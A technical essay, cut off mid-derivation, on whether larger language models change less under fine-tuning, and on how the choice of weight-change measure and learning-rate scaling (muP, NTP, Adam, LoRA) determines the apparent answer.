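# Do larger language models change less under fine-tuning? How the choice of measure shapes the answer

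## What it means to say that a model changed less

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a network's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In fine-tuning, they train those weights further, for a shorter time, to adapt the model to something more specific, such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or declining dangerous requests. Because the fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the pretrained one, researchers can subtract one set of weights from the other to see how far fine-tuning moved them.

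Several lines of work suggest that larger models change less under fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) states that "Larger models require smaller updates", where the size of an update means the number of parameters that had to be trained. Mechanism reuse is the further claim that a large model changes less because it already had what the task needed. On this account, the fine-tuned model produces its new behaviour with internal computations the pretrained model already had, perhaps reweighted.

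If reuse does grow with model size, then most of what researchers learn about the internals of a large pretrained model should carry over to its fine-tuned versions. It would also suggest that safety training mainly strengthens or weakens existing computations, so the computations behind an unwanted behaviour presumably remain in the model.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much a model changed. Some researchers measure the distance between the weights before and after training. This practice has roots in theory. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, tracked the relative change in a network's weights as they made the network wider. Other researchers count the weights that fine-tuning leaves exactly unchanged. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*,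 looked for the smallest number of trainable parameters with which fine-tuning still works. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to pretrained weights and counted how often the resulting model was better at some task.

### Weights, steps and updates

In a language model, each position in the text has a hidden vector, a list of n numbers that the layers transform one after another. The length n is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Larger models are usually wider and deeper. Most of the weights are in weight matrices, grids of numbers whose sides grow with n. Multiplying a hidden vector h by a weight matrix W gives a new vector Wh, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of h.

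Training changes these matrices in small steps. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how fast the model's error would rise or fall as each weight increased. An optimizer then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate, η, scales the step. In plain gradient descent, a weight moves by η times its gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which mostly cancels the magnitude and leaves little more than the sign. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, note that a simplified Adam without momentum takes the sign of each gradient entry. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, gives the rule of thumb that Adam's step is about η per weight.

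With a learning rate of η = 0.00001, a thousand Adam steps can move a weight by at most about 0.01, and usually by much less, because steps in opposite directions cancel. The measured distance therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, both of which researchers choose before training.

The weight update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix W′ minus the pretrained matrix W, so it is the sum of the changes from every training step. Full fine-tuning trains every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W: W′ = W + BA. B has only r columns and A has only r rows. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and r = 8, B and A contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with about 16.8 million in W. However, BA can act on at most r independent directions.

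### Four changes to a small matrix

The size of a change to the weights is only loosely related to its effect on the model's answers, as a layer of width 2 can show. Suppose the pretrained matrix W has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), and the model answers "yes" when the first output is larger than the second and "no" otherwise. The hidden vector (0.8, 1) gives the output (3.2, 3.0), so the answer is "yes". If fine-tuning changes the 3 to 3.3, the output becomes (3.2, 3.3) and the answer changes to "no".

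How big was that change? There are several ways to put a number on it:

- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For W it is √(16 + 9) = 5, and for the update it is 0.3.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For W it is 4, since (1, 0) becomes (4, 0) and no vector stretches more. For the update it is again 0.3.
- The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and is roughly the number of directions on which a matrix acts strongly. For W it is 25/16, or about 1.56. A 2×2 matrix that stretched everything equally would have a stable rank of 2. The update, which acts on one direction only, has a stable rank of 1.
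- Relative weight change is the norm of the update divided by the norm of the pretrained matrix. In the Frobenius norm it is 0.3/5, or 6%. In the spectral norm it is 0.3/4, or 7.5%.
- Per-parameter change is the root-mean-square size of the update's entries: √(0.3²/4) = 0.15.

Here is that update next to three others.

| Update | Rows of ΔW | Output for (0.8, 1) | Answer | Relative change (Frobenius) |
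|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | (0, 0), (0, 0.3) | (3.2, 3.3) | no | 6% |
| New connection | (0, 0), (0.3, 0) | (3.2, 3.24) | no | 6% |
| Doubling | (4, 0), (0, 3) | (6.4, 6.0) | yes | 100% |
| Cancelling | (5, −4), (5, −4) | (3.2, 3.0) | yes | 181% |

Doubling the matrix changes it by an amount equal to its own norm, but changes no answer for any input, because it doubles both sides of the comparison. The cancelling update is even larger, but it has no effect for this hidden vector because 5 × 0.8 and 4 × 1 are equal. If every hidden vector reaching the layer were a multiple of (0.8, 1), nobody could detect that update from the model's behaviour.

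The two 6% updates make the more troublesome pair. They agree on every measure in the list, and both flip the answer. But the reweighting strengthens a connection that the pretrained layer already had, while the other update opens a path from the first input to the second output where there was none. Only the reweighting looks like reuse, and no measure of size separates the two. (In a real network few weights are exactly zero, so the line between a stronger connection and a new one is blurrier than this.)

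The spectral norm does limit how much a layer's output can change. The length of the change, ΔWh, is at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of h, so an update with a small enough spectral norm leaves that layer's output nearly unchanged. But even a small change in one layer's output can affect the model's decision, because later layers can amplify it and a decision near its threshold, like 3.2 against 3.0, takes very little to flip.

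### Weights, function and mechanism

"The model changed less" can mean that its weights moved less, that its function (the mapping from inputs to outputs) changed less, or that its mechanism stayed the same. People often switch between these meanings without saying so, but in real models one can be true without the others about as easily as in the small matrix example.

The size of a change in a model's weights can be a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Shiromani compared training stages of several openly released models, including Olmo-3 and Tülu-3. A long stretch of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their norm, while behaviour drifted slowly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two candidate answers, moved the weights by between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of their norm but changed behaviour sharply. To compare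 the stages, Shiromani estimated how much an update shifts the model's next-word probabilities and divided that by the shift from a random update of the same size. This ratio, which the paper calls leverage, was about 1 for pretraining, about 5 for supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and between roughly 400 and 23,000 for DPO.

Leverage also varied within one kind of training. With the standard losses, it fell as supervised fine-tuning and DPO runs moved away from their starting point. It also differed between model sizes. At the same relative distance, supervised fine-tuning had four to six times as much leverage in a 7-billion-parameter model as in a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion figures come from single runs. Because leverage is a ratio to random change at each size, they also don't show that the larger model's outputs moved more in absolute terms. But the difference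 makes it risky to treat a shorter distance in a larger model as a smaller effect.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran something close to a full-scale version of the small-matrix example on Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly before post-training and 64.5% after it. When Altaf instead gave the pretrained model random updates with the same Frobenius norm as the real update in each matrix, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. One of these random updates also had the real update's exact singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions), and therefore the same spectral norm and stable rank, but it reduced accuracy just as much.

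How much a model's function has changed also depends on which inputs are used to test it. On plain Wikipedia text, the random updates, which broke the model, raised Altaf's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.1 to 33.1. The real update, which produced a working assistant, raised it to 50.1, so by this test it changed the function more than the random updates did.

Where a model changes matters as well as how much it changes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes two versions of a 120-billion-parameter model whose weights changed by about the same relative amount, three parts in 100,000, but whose benchmark scores improved by different amounts. One version stored some of its matrices in a 4-bit number format too coarse to represent such a small change, so those matrices stayed the same. In the other version, the same matrices accounted for 43%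 of the total change.

Two networks can also do the same thing by different means. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), small networks all learned addition, some with a concentrated circuit and some with one spread across the network. When fine-tuned on subtraction, networks with the concentrated circuit needed 640 passes through the data. Those with the spread-out circuit needed 1,540, no better than the 1,410 needed by a network trained on subtraction from scratch. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the networks' answers to addition problems. But when the new task kept addition's hidden features and changed only the final readout, both kinds of network learned it at least twice as fast as from scratch, and neither had a consistent advantage.

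The argument about large models depends on inferring how much a model's mechanism changed from how much its weights changed. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) tested this inference directly for vision and satellite-image models. They measured relative weight change in the Frobenius norm and whether the strongest directions of each pretrained matrix survived fine-tuning. The two were correlated, but random updates of the same norm left those directions far more intact than fine-tuning did, so the size of the update did not determine whether the structure survived. They also warn that well-preserved structure can mean that the model hasn't adapted enough, so they consider it alongside performance on the task.

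What a change does is better evidence of reuse than how small it is. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) start from the familiar evidence that small changes suffice and conclude that the base model already has the capacity for the tasks. In their main experiment, they froze the model and trained a single vector per layer to add to the hidden vectors, which matched LoRA's accuracy across 17 tasks. Because the added vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. This would be true even if the added vectors were large.

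### The no-difference baseline

Even without considering mechanism, it is harder than it sounds to tell whether fine-tuning changes larger models by a smaller amount, because the measures of change themselves vary with matrix size.

We can widen the small layer by placing k copies of W along the diagonal of a bigger matrix, with zeros everywhere else. The new layer has width 2k and makes k separate comparisons. If we then apply the 0.3 reweighting to only one copy, the computation changes in the same way at any width, because exactly one comparison tips.

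| Width | Relative change (Frobenius) | Relative change (spectral) | Per-parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 7.5% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 3% | 7.5% | 0.0375 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 0.0015 |

Three measures of the same edit give different results. The widest layer changed a tenth as much as the narrowest by relative Frobenius change and a hundredth as much by per-parameter change, while the spectral norm shows no trend with width.

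The solution is to first work out how a measure would vary with model size if fine-tuning had the same effect on the model's computation at every size. Only a departure from this no-difference baseline is evidence that size made a difference. In this example, the baseline falls as 1/√n for relative Frobenius change and as 1/n for per-parameter change, and it is flat for relative spectral change. If relative Frobenius change fell more slowly than 1/√n, that would be some evidence that larger models change *more*, even though the measured value would still fall with size.

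If the wider layer had needed the reweighting in all k copies, the update's stable rank would have been k instead of 1, and relative Frobenius change would have stayed at 6% at every width. So the right baseline for the Frobenius norm depends on whether the number of directions in an update grows with the model, which someone has to measure or argue for. In real training, it also depends on the parameterization, the rule for how initial weights and learning rates scale with width. One such rule, muP (maximal update parametrization), keeps the change in hidden features the same size at every width. Yang and colleagues observe that whether weights in wide networks "move only a negligible amount" depends on whether one measures entry size or spectral norm.

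Altaf's paper is a precedent for giving each measure its own baseline, although it compares updates with random matrices rather than comparing models of different sizes. By one common way of counting the directions in which weights changed, a fine-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had 97% of the maximum possible rank, close to the 99.6% for a purely random matrix. The same update's stable rank, however, was 4.5 times lower than the value for noise.

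Altaf also re-examined a 2025 argument by Wu and colleagues that post-training must be superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the weight matrices (a count of the directions they use that gives weaker directions less weight). In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed that rank by 0.13%. A random update of the same size, one of those that cut the model's mathematics score from 59.5% to about 5%, changed it by 0.5%.

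## The same training measured in two norms as width grows

We chose the edit to the widened layer above by hand, but in real training the update comes from gradients. They give it a particular shape, which determines how each measure should vary with width. Yang and colleagues worked out that when a network's hidden vectors change by the same proportion at every width, the relative weight change stays constant in the spectral norm as width grows but falls in the Frobenius norm.

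### What constant feature change requires

Yang and colleagues want the typical entry of a hidden vector, which they call a feature, to have a size of about 1 at every width and to change by about 1 in a training step. Here "about 1" means 1 up to a factor that doesn't depend on width, so a change of 0.01 at every width would also qualify. A vector with n entries of size 1 has length √n, so the hidden vector and its change should both have lengths proportional to √n. If the change grew faster than √n, training would become unstable in wide networks. If it grew more slowly, the features of very wide networks would barely change during training.

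The derivation begins with a network made only of matrices, each multiplying the vector produced by the one before. The network takes one step of plain gradient descent on one example. Each layer receives n_in numbers (its fan-in) and produces n_out numbers (its fan-out).

The input has length √n_in and the output should have length √n_out, so the matrix W has to stretch the input by √(n_out/n_in). The spectral norm of W is the most it stretches any vector, which can be much larger in general but not in a random matrix. If the entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, W stretches a typical vector by about σ√n_out and has a spectral norm of about σ(√n_in + √n_out). In a square layer these differ by a factor of two at any width, so the spectral norm also has to scale as √(n_out/n_in).

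For the update, gradient descent on one example gives

ΔW = −η g hᵀ

where h is the vector entering the layer and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. The entry in row i and column j is −η times g_i times h_j. A matrix like this acts on a single direction: it picks out the part of an incoming vector that points along h and turns it into a multiple of g. The vector it stretches most is h itself. The spectral norm usually gives only an upper limit on the change in a layer's output, but here the limit is exact, and the length of ΔWh equals the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of h. Since ΔWh should have length √n_out and h has length √n_in, the spectral norm of ΔW also has to scale as √(n_out/n_in).

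The layer's output also changes because earlier layers have changed h. Multiplying out (W + ΔW)(h + Δh) gives two extra terms, WΔh and ΔWΔh. With the spectral norms above, neither term can grow faster than ΔWh as the network widens, so the total change in output still scales like ΔWh unless the terms cancel.

In a square layer, fan-out equals fan-in, so both spectral norms should stay constant as width grows. In a layer that expands its input fourfold, as many layers in language models do, both should scale as √4 = 2 at any width. In either case, the ratio of the two norms doesn't depend on width.

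Real training uses many examples per step, so each step is an average of one such matrix per example and could act on as many directions as there are examples. Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank of single steps in a layer of width 300, in networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Even with large batches, it stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, and the step remained well aligned with the incoming vectors. This is probably because the hidden vectors of different photographs, and the gradients flowing back from them, were concentrated in a few directions. Yang and colleagues also prove that the update's Frobenius and spectral norms stay within a constant factor of each other for Adam and for transformers (the architecture behind most language models), provided the number of steps is fixed while the width goes to infinity.

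### Small entries that add up

For a square matrix of width n, Yang and colleagues convert these requirements into the other measures of size, ignoring constant factors:

| Matrix | Stable rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial W | n | 1 | √n | 1/√n |
| Update ΔW | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/n |

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values. A random W stretches about n directions by roughly 1 each, so its squared Frobenius norm is about n. The update stretches only one direction, or a handful, and its squared Frobenius norm stays near 1. (More exactly, a random square matrix has a stable rank of n/4, which is the value that Altaf uses as a noise baseline.)

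W and ΔW contribute equally to the new output, even though the entries of ΔW are only of size 1/n. In a layer of width 4,096, a typical initial weight is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the update moves it by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, which is 1.6% of the weight's size.

Each output is a sum of 4,096 products of a weight and a feature. In Wh, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the signs of the features, so the products mostly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of their number, giving 64 × 1/64 = 1. In ΔWh, the gradient has matched the sign of every entry to the feature it multiplies, so the products all have the same sign and add up to 4,096 × 1/4,096 = 1. A layer four times as wide adds up four times as many products, so each weight needs to move only a quarter as far to give the same sum.

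The no-difference baseline for per-parameter change therefore falls as 1/n, as it did in the widened layer.

### An exact conversion between the norms

The link between the norms doesn't depend on any of this theory. By the definition of stable rank, a matrix's Frobenius norm equals its spectral norm times the square root of its stable rank. Writing this out for ΔW and for W, and dividing one by the other, gives

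relative Frobenius change = relative spectral change × √(stable rank of ΔW ÷ stable rank of W)

This holds for any two matrices. In the 2×2 example, the reweighting had a relative spectral change of 7.5%, and the stable ranks were 1 and 1.56. The formula gives 7.5% × √(1/1.56) = 6%, which matches the direct calculation.

For a wide layer that follows the scaling above, with all constants set to 1, the numbers are:

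| Width | Relative spectral change | Relative Frobenius change | Per-parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% | 3.1% | 0.00098 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 1.6% | 0.00024 |
| 16,384 | 100% | 0.8% | 0.00006 |

If the relative spectral change were 10% at every width, every number in the table would be ten times smaller, but the trends would be the same. In both cases the Frobenius measure falls by a factor of four from the narrowest layer to the widest, while the features change by the same amount at every width.

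The conversion also makes it risky to compare models at equal Frobenius distance. Suppose a rank-one update changes each of these three layers by 1% in the Frobenius norm. The relative spectral changes are 32%, 64% and 128%, so the same distance has four times the potential effect in the widest layer as in the narrowest. Yang and colleagues raise this point against a family of optimizers that make each layer's step a fixed fraction of its Frobenius norm, and argue that the fraction should shrink as 1/√n.

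Width might also explain part of the four- to sixfold gap in leverage that Shiromani found between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 0.5-billion one. The random update that leverage uses for comparison has the same Frobenius norm, but the signs of its entries are unrelated to the features. With entries of size 1/n, it changes each output by about 1/√n. The advantage of an aligned, low-rank update over a random one should therefore grow as √n, or as n for measures of effect that depend on the square of the change. In the Qwen2.5 family, for instance, the 7-billion model is four times as wide as the 0.5-billion one, which would give a factor of 2 or 4 even if the two models had learned the same things.

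### Two parameterizations and two kinds of decline

The parameterization determines whether features change equally at every width. The spectral condition is equivalent to muP. To satisfy it with plain gradient descent, a developer keeps the learning rate of the square hidden layers constant as the network widens and initializes the output layer's weights at a size of about 1/n.

Theorists have studied the neural tangent parameterization (NTP) heavily because it makes very wide networks easy to analyse. Unlike muP, it starts the output weights at the larger size of 1/√n and divides each layer's learning rate by its fan-in. The larger output weights make the gradients in the hidden layers √n times larger than under muP, but the learning rate there is n times smaller, so the hidden update is √n times too small to keep feature change constant.

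Yang and colleagues tested both rules on networks with three weight matrices and widths from 16 to 4,096. The networks learned to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 CIFAR-10 images. Each trained for 10,000 steps on the full set of images, which brought the average training error close to zero at every width. The researchers then compared each network before and after training.

| Quantity | Under muP | Under NTP |
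|---|---|---|
| Relative change in hidden features | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n |
| Relative spectral change of the middle matrix | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n |
| Alignment of the output layer with the hidden vectors after training | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n |
| Relative Frobenius change of the middle matrix | Falls (predicted: 1/√n) | Falls (predicted: 1/n) |

Alignment here means how close the output layer comes to stretching the hidden vectors by its full spectral norm. It starts at about 1/√n under both rules because the output weights are initially random. Training aligns the output layer with the hidden vectors under muP but barely changes their alignment under NTP.

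In the muP column, features and spectral norms showed no trend over a 256-fold range of widths, but the relative Frobenius change fell steadily. Someone who plotted only the Frobenius measure would have concluded that the wider networks hardly needed to change.

In an earlier experiment, Lee and colleagues used NTP to train networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative Frobenius change fell as 1/n for the matrices between hidden layers and as 1/√n for the input and output matrices. Results like these contributed to the common claim that "the weights don't move" in very wide networks. Yang and colleagues cite this experiment when they warn that the Frobenius norm can mislead.

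Under NTP, the relative spectral change in the matrices between hidden layers falls as 1/√n. The stable rank of W grows with n while that of the update doesn't, so the conversion formula adds another factor of 1/√n. Together they give the 1/n decline that Lee and colleagues measured. Half of the exponent therefore reflects a smaller change in the features, and half comes from the choice of norm. The input and output matrices each have one side that stays fixed as the network widens, so their stable ranks can't grow and none of their 1/√n decline comes from the norm.

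So the wide NTP networks changed less internally but still fitted their training data, because many small feature changes add up at the output. Under NTP, each of the n features changes by about 1/√n and is multiplied by an output weight of about 1/√n. When the signs match, the total is about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. Under muP, each feature changes by about 1 and is multiplied by an output weight of about 1/n, so the total is again about 1, although the hidden vector moves farther than under NTP.

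Lee and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, networks of this kind behave like linear models. The network's response to a change in each weight stays as it was at the start of training, and training only determines how much each of these fixed responses contributes. This is about as close to mechanism reuse as a network can get, although the reused computations are random.

But width alone doesn't produce the effect, since the muP networks had the same widths and showed no such trend. Yang and colleagues note that rescaling the network's output, with a matching cut to the learning rate, turns NTP into muP. An experimenter can therefore create or remove a real decline in feature change by adjusting a few scale factors. Even if larger models do change less internally, the training recipe might be the only reason, and for fine-tuning that recipe includes the learning rate people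 choose at each size.

With Adam, muP takes a different form. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (Dey, Bergsma and Hestness, 2024) summarises it as dividing both the variance of the initial hidden weights and their learning rate by the factor by which the width grows. In a model four times as wide, the variance falls to a quarter, so a typical initial weight is half as large. The learning rate also falls to a quarter, and the step shrinks with it because Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate. The step is therefore half as large relative to the weight, which is the same 1/√n decline as before.

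In muP, the hidden weights are initialized with variance 1/n, so their typical size is 1/√n, and the ratio of the update's Frobenius norm to the matrix's falls as width grows. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, mistakenly describe this ratio as independent of width, which would be true if a typical initial weight had size 1/n. The error doesn't undermine the paper's main experimental result, that the best learning rate under its recipe stayed the same as models became up to eight times wider. But a researcher who used a constant ratio as the no-difference baseline would take an ordinary 1/√n decline as evidence that larger models change less.

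### From random networks to fine-tuned language models

The 1/√n baseline assumes that the stable rank of W grows in proportion to width and that the stable rank of ΔW does not grow. Both assumptions are reasonable for a random network after a few steps. Fine-tuning starts from a trained matrix and sums the updates from hundreds or thousands of steps, so either assumption could fail.

Yang and colleagues prove that under muP, as the width n goes to infinity, a hidden matrix keeps a spectral norm of about 1 and a Frobenius norm of about √n after any fixed number of training steps. In that limit, the random starting weights are larger than everything the network has learned, at least in the Frobenius norm. Real pretraining is far from the limit, with widths in the thousands and often hundreds of thousands of steps. It also usually includes weight decay, which gradually erases the random start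 by shrinking every weight at each step.

Measurements confirm that trained matrices differ from random ones. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different positions in the text, dropped sharply early in pretraining and then levelled off. Stable rank fell throughout a preliminary stage of training on formal logical derivations, but soon levelled off when that stage used other kinds of symbolic data. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports generally small stable ranks in the pretrained language models Phi-2 and GPT-J, varying by layer and type of matrix. In the paper's training experiments, stronger weight decay lowered stable rank.

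Altaf fine-tuned every weight of two small models on 10,000 instruction-following examples, then measured the stable rank of both the pretrained matrices and their updates. Each was expressed as a fraction of the maximum possible rank and averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Model | Random matrices | Pretrained W | Fine-tuning update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.436 | 0.178 | 0.097 |
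| SmolLM2-360M | 0.354 | 0.140 | 0.025 |

(The random values exceed a quarter because many of the matrices aren't square.)

In both models, the pretrained matrices have about 40% of the stable rank of random ones. The updates differ more from the theory. A rank-one update to a matrix 900 wide would have a stable-rank fraction of about 0.001, and the measured values are 25 to 100 times higher. The relative changes in the two norms are therefore much closer here than in the one-step calculation. Using the averages in the conversion formula, the relative Frobenius change is about 74% of the relative spectral change in Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 42% in SmolLM2-360M, compared with about 7% for a rank-one update to a random square matrix of width 900.

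These two percentages also show that comparing models from different families can mislead. The models are close in size and had nearly the same fine-tuning, but a 1% change in the Frobenius norm corresponds to a spectral change of about 1.4% in one and 2.4% in the other. Under the simple theory, a gap that large would require a threefold difference in width.

The length and content of training also affect how concentrated the update is. When Altaf trained on Python code for more steps, with 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens (word fragments), the update's stable rank rose by about a fifth in both models. Training on text with scrambled word order produced much more concentrated updates, with fractions of 0.042 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.009 in SmolLM2-360M. A comparison between model sizes therefore has to hold the data and the amount of training fixed, or measure the stable ranks and correct for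 them.

### Does the update's rank grow with the model?

The 1/√n baseline still applies when updates have a stable rank well above 1, as long as the stable rank doesn't grow with width. If every update had a stable rank of 50 whatever the model's width, the relative Frobenius change would be about seven times higher than for a rank-one update, but it would fall just as fast as width grows.

The experiment with 200 photographs can't settle this. Its results fit the theory even though every network took more steps than its width, and the derivation strictly covers only a number of steps that is small relative to the width. But the experiment had only two classes and one output, and each step could act on at most 200 directions. Fine-tuning a language model involves thousands of possible output words and often millions of tokens, so a wider model has room to use more directions.

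The best evidence across sizes comes from Gröger and colleagues. Alongside their LoRA runs, they trained the same matrices directly, with no limit on the rank of the update, in 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They trained for four traits, such as answering in a particular language or persona, and three simple operations, such as copying the input. The median stable rank of these updates was 47.

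The stable rank showed no clear growth with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 45, 64, 53 and 51 for models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Width grows fourfold over that range, so a stable rank proportional to width would have risen from 45 to 180. Three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had values of 60, 61 and 60, and the largest model in the study, Qwen3.6-27B, had 62. The values varied more between families, from 34 in Mistral-7B to 113 in SmolLM2-1.7B, than with size within any one family.

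This supports the assumption of constant rank for narrow fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about broad post-training, where a larger model might pick up more distinct things from the same data. Here is how the no-difference baseline depends on the two stable ranks, if the relative spectral change is the same at every width:

| Stable rank of pretrained W | Stable rank of ΔW | Relative Frobenius change after a fourfold increase in width |
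|---|---|---|
| Grows as n | Constant | Falls to 50% |
| Grows as n | Grows as √n | Falls to 71% |
| Grows as n | Grows as n | Unchanged |
| Grows as √n | Constant | Falls to 71% |
| Constant | Constant | Unchanged |
| Grows as √n | Grows as n | Rises to 141% |

The results from Gröger and colleagues favour the rows with a constant update rank. To choose between those rows, we would need the stable rank of pretrained matrices at several widths within one model family. Altaf's fractions for pretrained matrices, 0.178 and 0.140, come from two families at nearly the same size, so we can't infer a trend from them.

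Suppose pretrained matrices have a stable rank of 15% of their width, close to Altaf's values, and updates have a stable rank of 50 at every size. The relative Frobenius change would then be 57% of the relative spectral change at a width of 1,024, 29% at 4,096 and 14% at 16,384. These percentages are much higher than in the one-step calculation, but the fourfold decline is the same. I think this decline is the most reasonable default for narrow fine-tuning, though it would be shallower if the stable rank of pretrained matrices grows more slowly than their width.

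The relative spectral change can also mislead in pretrained models. In a random matrix, the largest stretch is close to the typical one, so dividing by the spectral norm of W fairly compares the update with what the layer normally does. Altaf's averages imply that the spectral norm of a pretrained matrix is about 1.6 times that of a random matrix with the same shape and Frobenius norm. A few directions have become unusually strong, and ordinary hidden vectors may not point along them. If those directions become more dominant in larger models, the relative spectral change will fall with size even when fine-tuning has the same effect on the features. Researchers can check for this by comparing each matrix's spectral norm with how much it stretches the hidden vectors that reach it.

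## Fine-tuning learning rates and model width

The 1/√n baseline describes fine-tuning that changes a model's features by the same proportion at every width. Whether real training does this depends heavily on the learning rate. People who fine-tune models of several sizes might keep the learning rate the same, lower it a little for the larger models, or lower it a lot. Depending on that choice, the same models trained on the same data can seem to change either more or less as they get bigger.

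### One step under three conventions

Take a square matrix of width n and the simplified Adam that moves every weight by exactly η, in whichever direction reduces the error. For a single training example the gradient is g hᵀ, so the step is

ΔW = −η sign(g) sign(h)ᵀ

where sign replaces each entry of a vector with +1 or −1. This matrix has n² entries of size η, so its Frobenius norm is √(n²η²) = ηn. Every row is the same pattern of signs or its reverse, which means that the step acts on only one direction, and its spectral norm is therefore also ηn.

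If the pretrained matrix has entries of about 1/√n, its Frobenius norm is √n and its spectral norm is about 1, ignoring constant factors. Dividing gives

relative Frobenius change ≈ η√n

relative spectral change ≈ ηn

Here is what happens to each measure as width grows, under three ways of setting the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Per-parameter change | Relative change (Frobenius) | Relative change (spectral) |
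|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Grows as √n | Grows as n |
| Proportional to 1/√n | Falls as 1/√n | Constant | Grows as √n |
| Proportional to 1/n | Falls as 1/n | Falls as 1/√n | Constant |

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model of width 1,024 with a learning rate of 0.00001. One step changes the matrix by about 0.03% in the Frobenius norm and 1% in the spectral norm. In a model of width 4,096, the same learning rate gives 0.06% and 4%. Halving the rate for the wider model gives 0.03% and 2%, and quartering it gives 0.016% and 1%. A plot of relative Frobenius change against width would therefore rise, stay flat or fall, depending only on how the researcher scaled the learning rate. The features change equally at both widths only when the rate is quartered, and the 1/√n decline appears in that case.

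The Frobenius column holds for any step that moves every weight by η, whatever the signs. The spectral column holds only if the signs also line up with the hidden vector. If the signs were random, the step's spectral norm would be about 2η√n, and the relative spectral change would grow as η√n, like the relative Frobenius change. A batch of many different examples presumably gives a spectral change between these two cases.

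Both columns also depend on the size of the pretrained weights, and not every developer shrinks the initial weights as 1/√n. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) drew nearly all of their initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every model size. If trained weights kept that size, the relative Frobenius change would be η/0.02 at any width, so it would be flat under a constant learning rate and fall as 1/n under the last convention. The two assumptions give the same weight size at a width of 2,500, but pretraining changes the weights, so a careful comparison would report the typical size of the trained weights for each model.

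A fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and most of their movement cancels. Shiromani re-ran the published DPO recipe for OLMo-2-1B, which takes 2,955 steps with a learning rate that peaks at 0.0000025 and then falls steadily. A weight that moved in the same direction at every step would travel about 0.0037, a relative change of about 17% for a model of width n = 2,048 with typical weights of size 1/√n. The measured change was 0.085%, about two hundred times smaller.

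The trends in the table apply to whole runs if steps cancel to the same degree at every model size. If steps cancel more in larger models, the total distance those models move will be shorter than the trends suggest. Reuse would probably show up as this extra cancellation, if it affected the distance at all. Adam mostly ignores the size of the gradient, so a model that already does the task well takes steps nearly as long as those of a model that does it badly, but its gradients are more likely to point in different directions from one batch to the next.

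### Which learning rate keeps fine-tuning stable?

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the learning rate should depend on width. They require, as in muP, that each step change a layer's output features by about the same amount at every width. They assume that the features entering the layer, and the gradients coming back to it, have entries of size about 1.

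In full fine-tuning, the step above changes every output by about ηn, because n products with matching signs add up. The learning rate η therefore has to fall as 1/n, which is the same rule muP gives for Adam.

LoRA adds αBA to the frozen matrix, where α is a fixed multiplier and B and A are thin matrices. One of the two starts with random entries and the other starts at zero, so their product is zero when training begins. The answer depends on which one starts random.

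Suppose B starts random and A starts at zero, with a multiplier of 1. A first turns the hidden vector into r intermediate numbers. An update to A changes each number by a sum of n aligned products, or about ηn. B then mixes the r numbers using random weights of size 1/√r. The terms partly cancel, so the output also changes by about ηn. The learning rate η therefore has to fall as 1/n, as in full fine-tuning.

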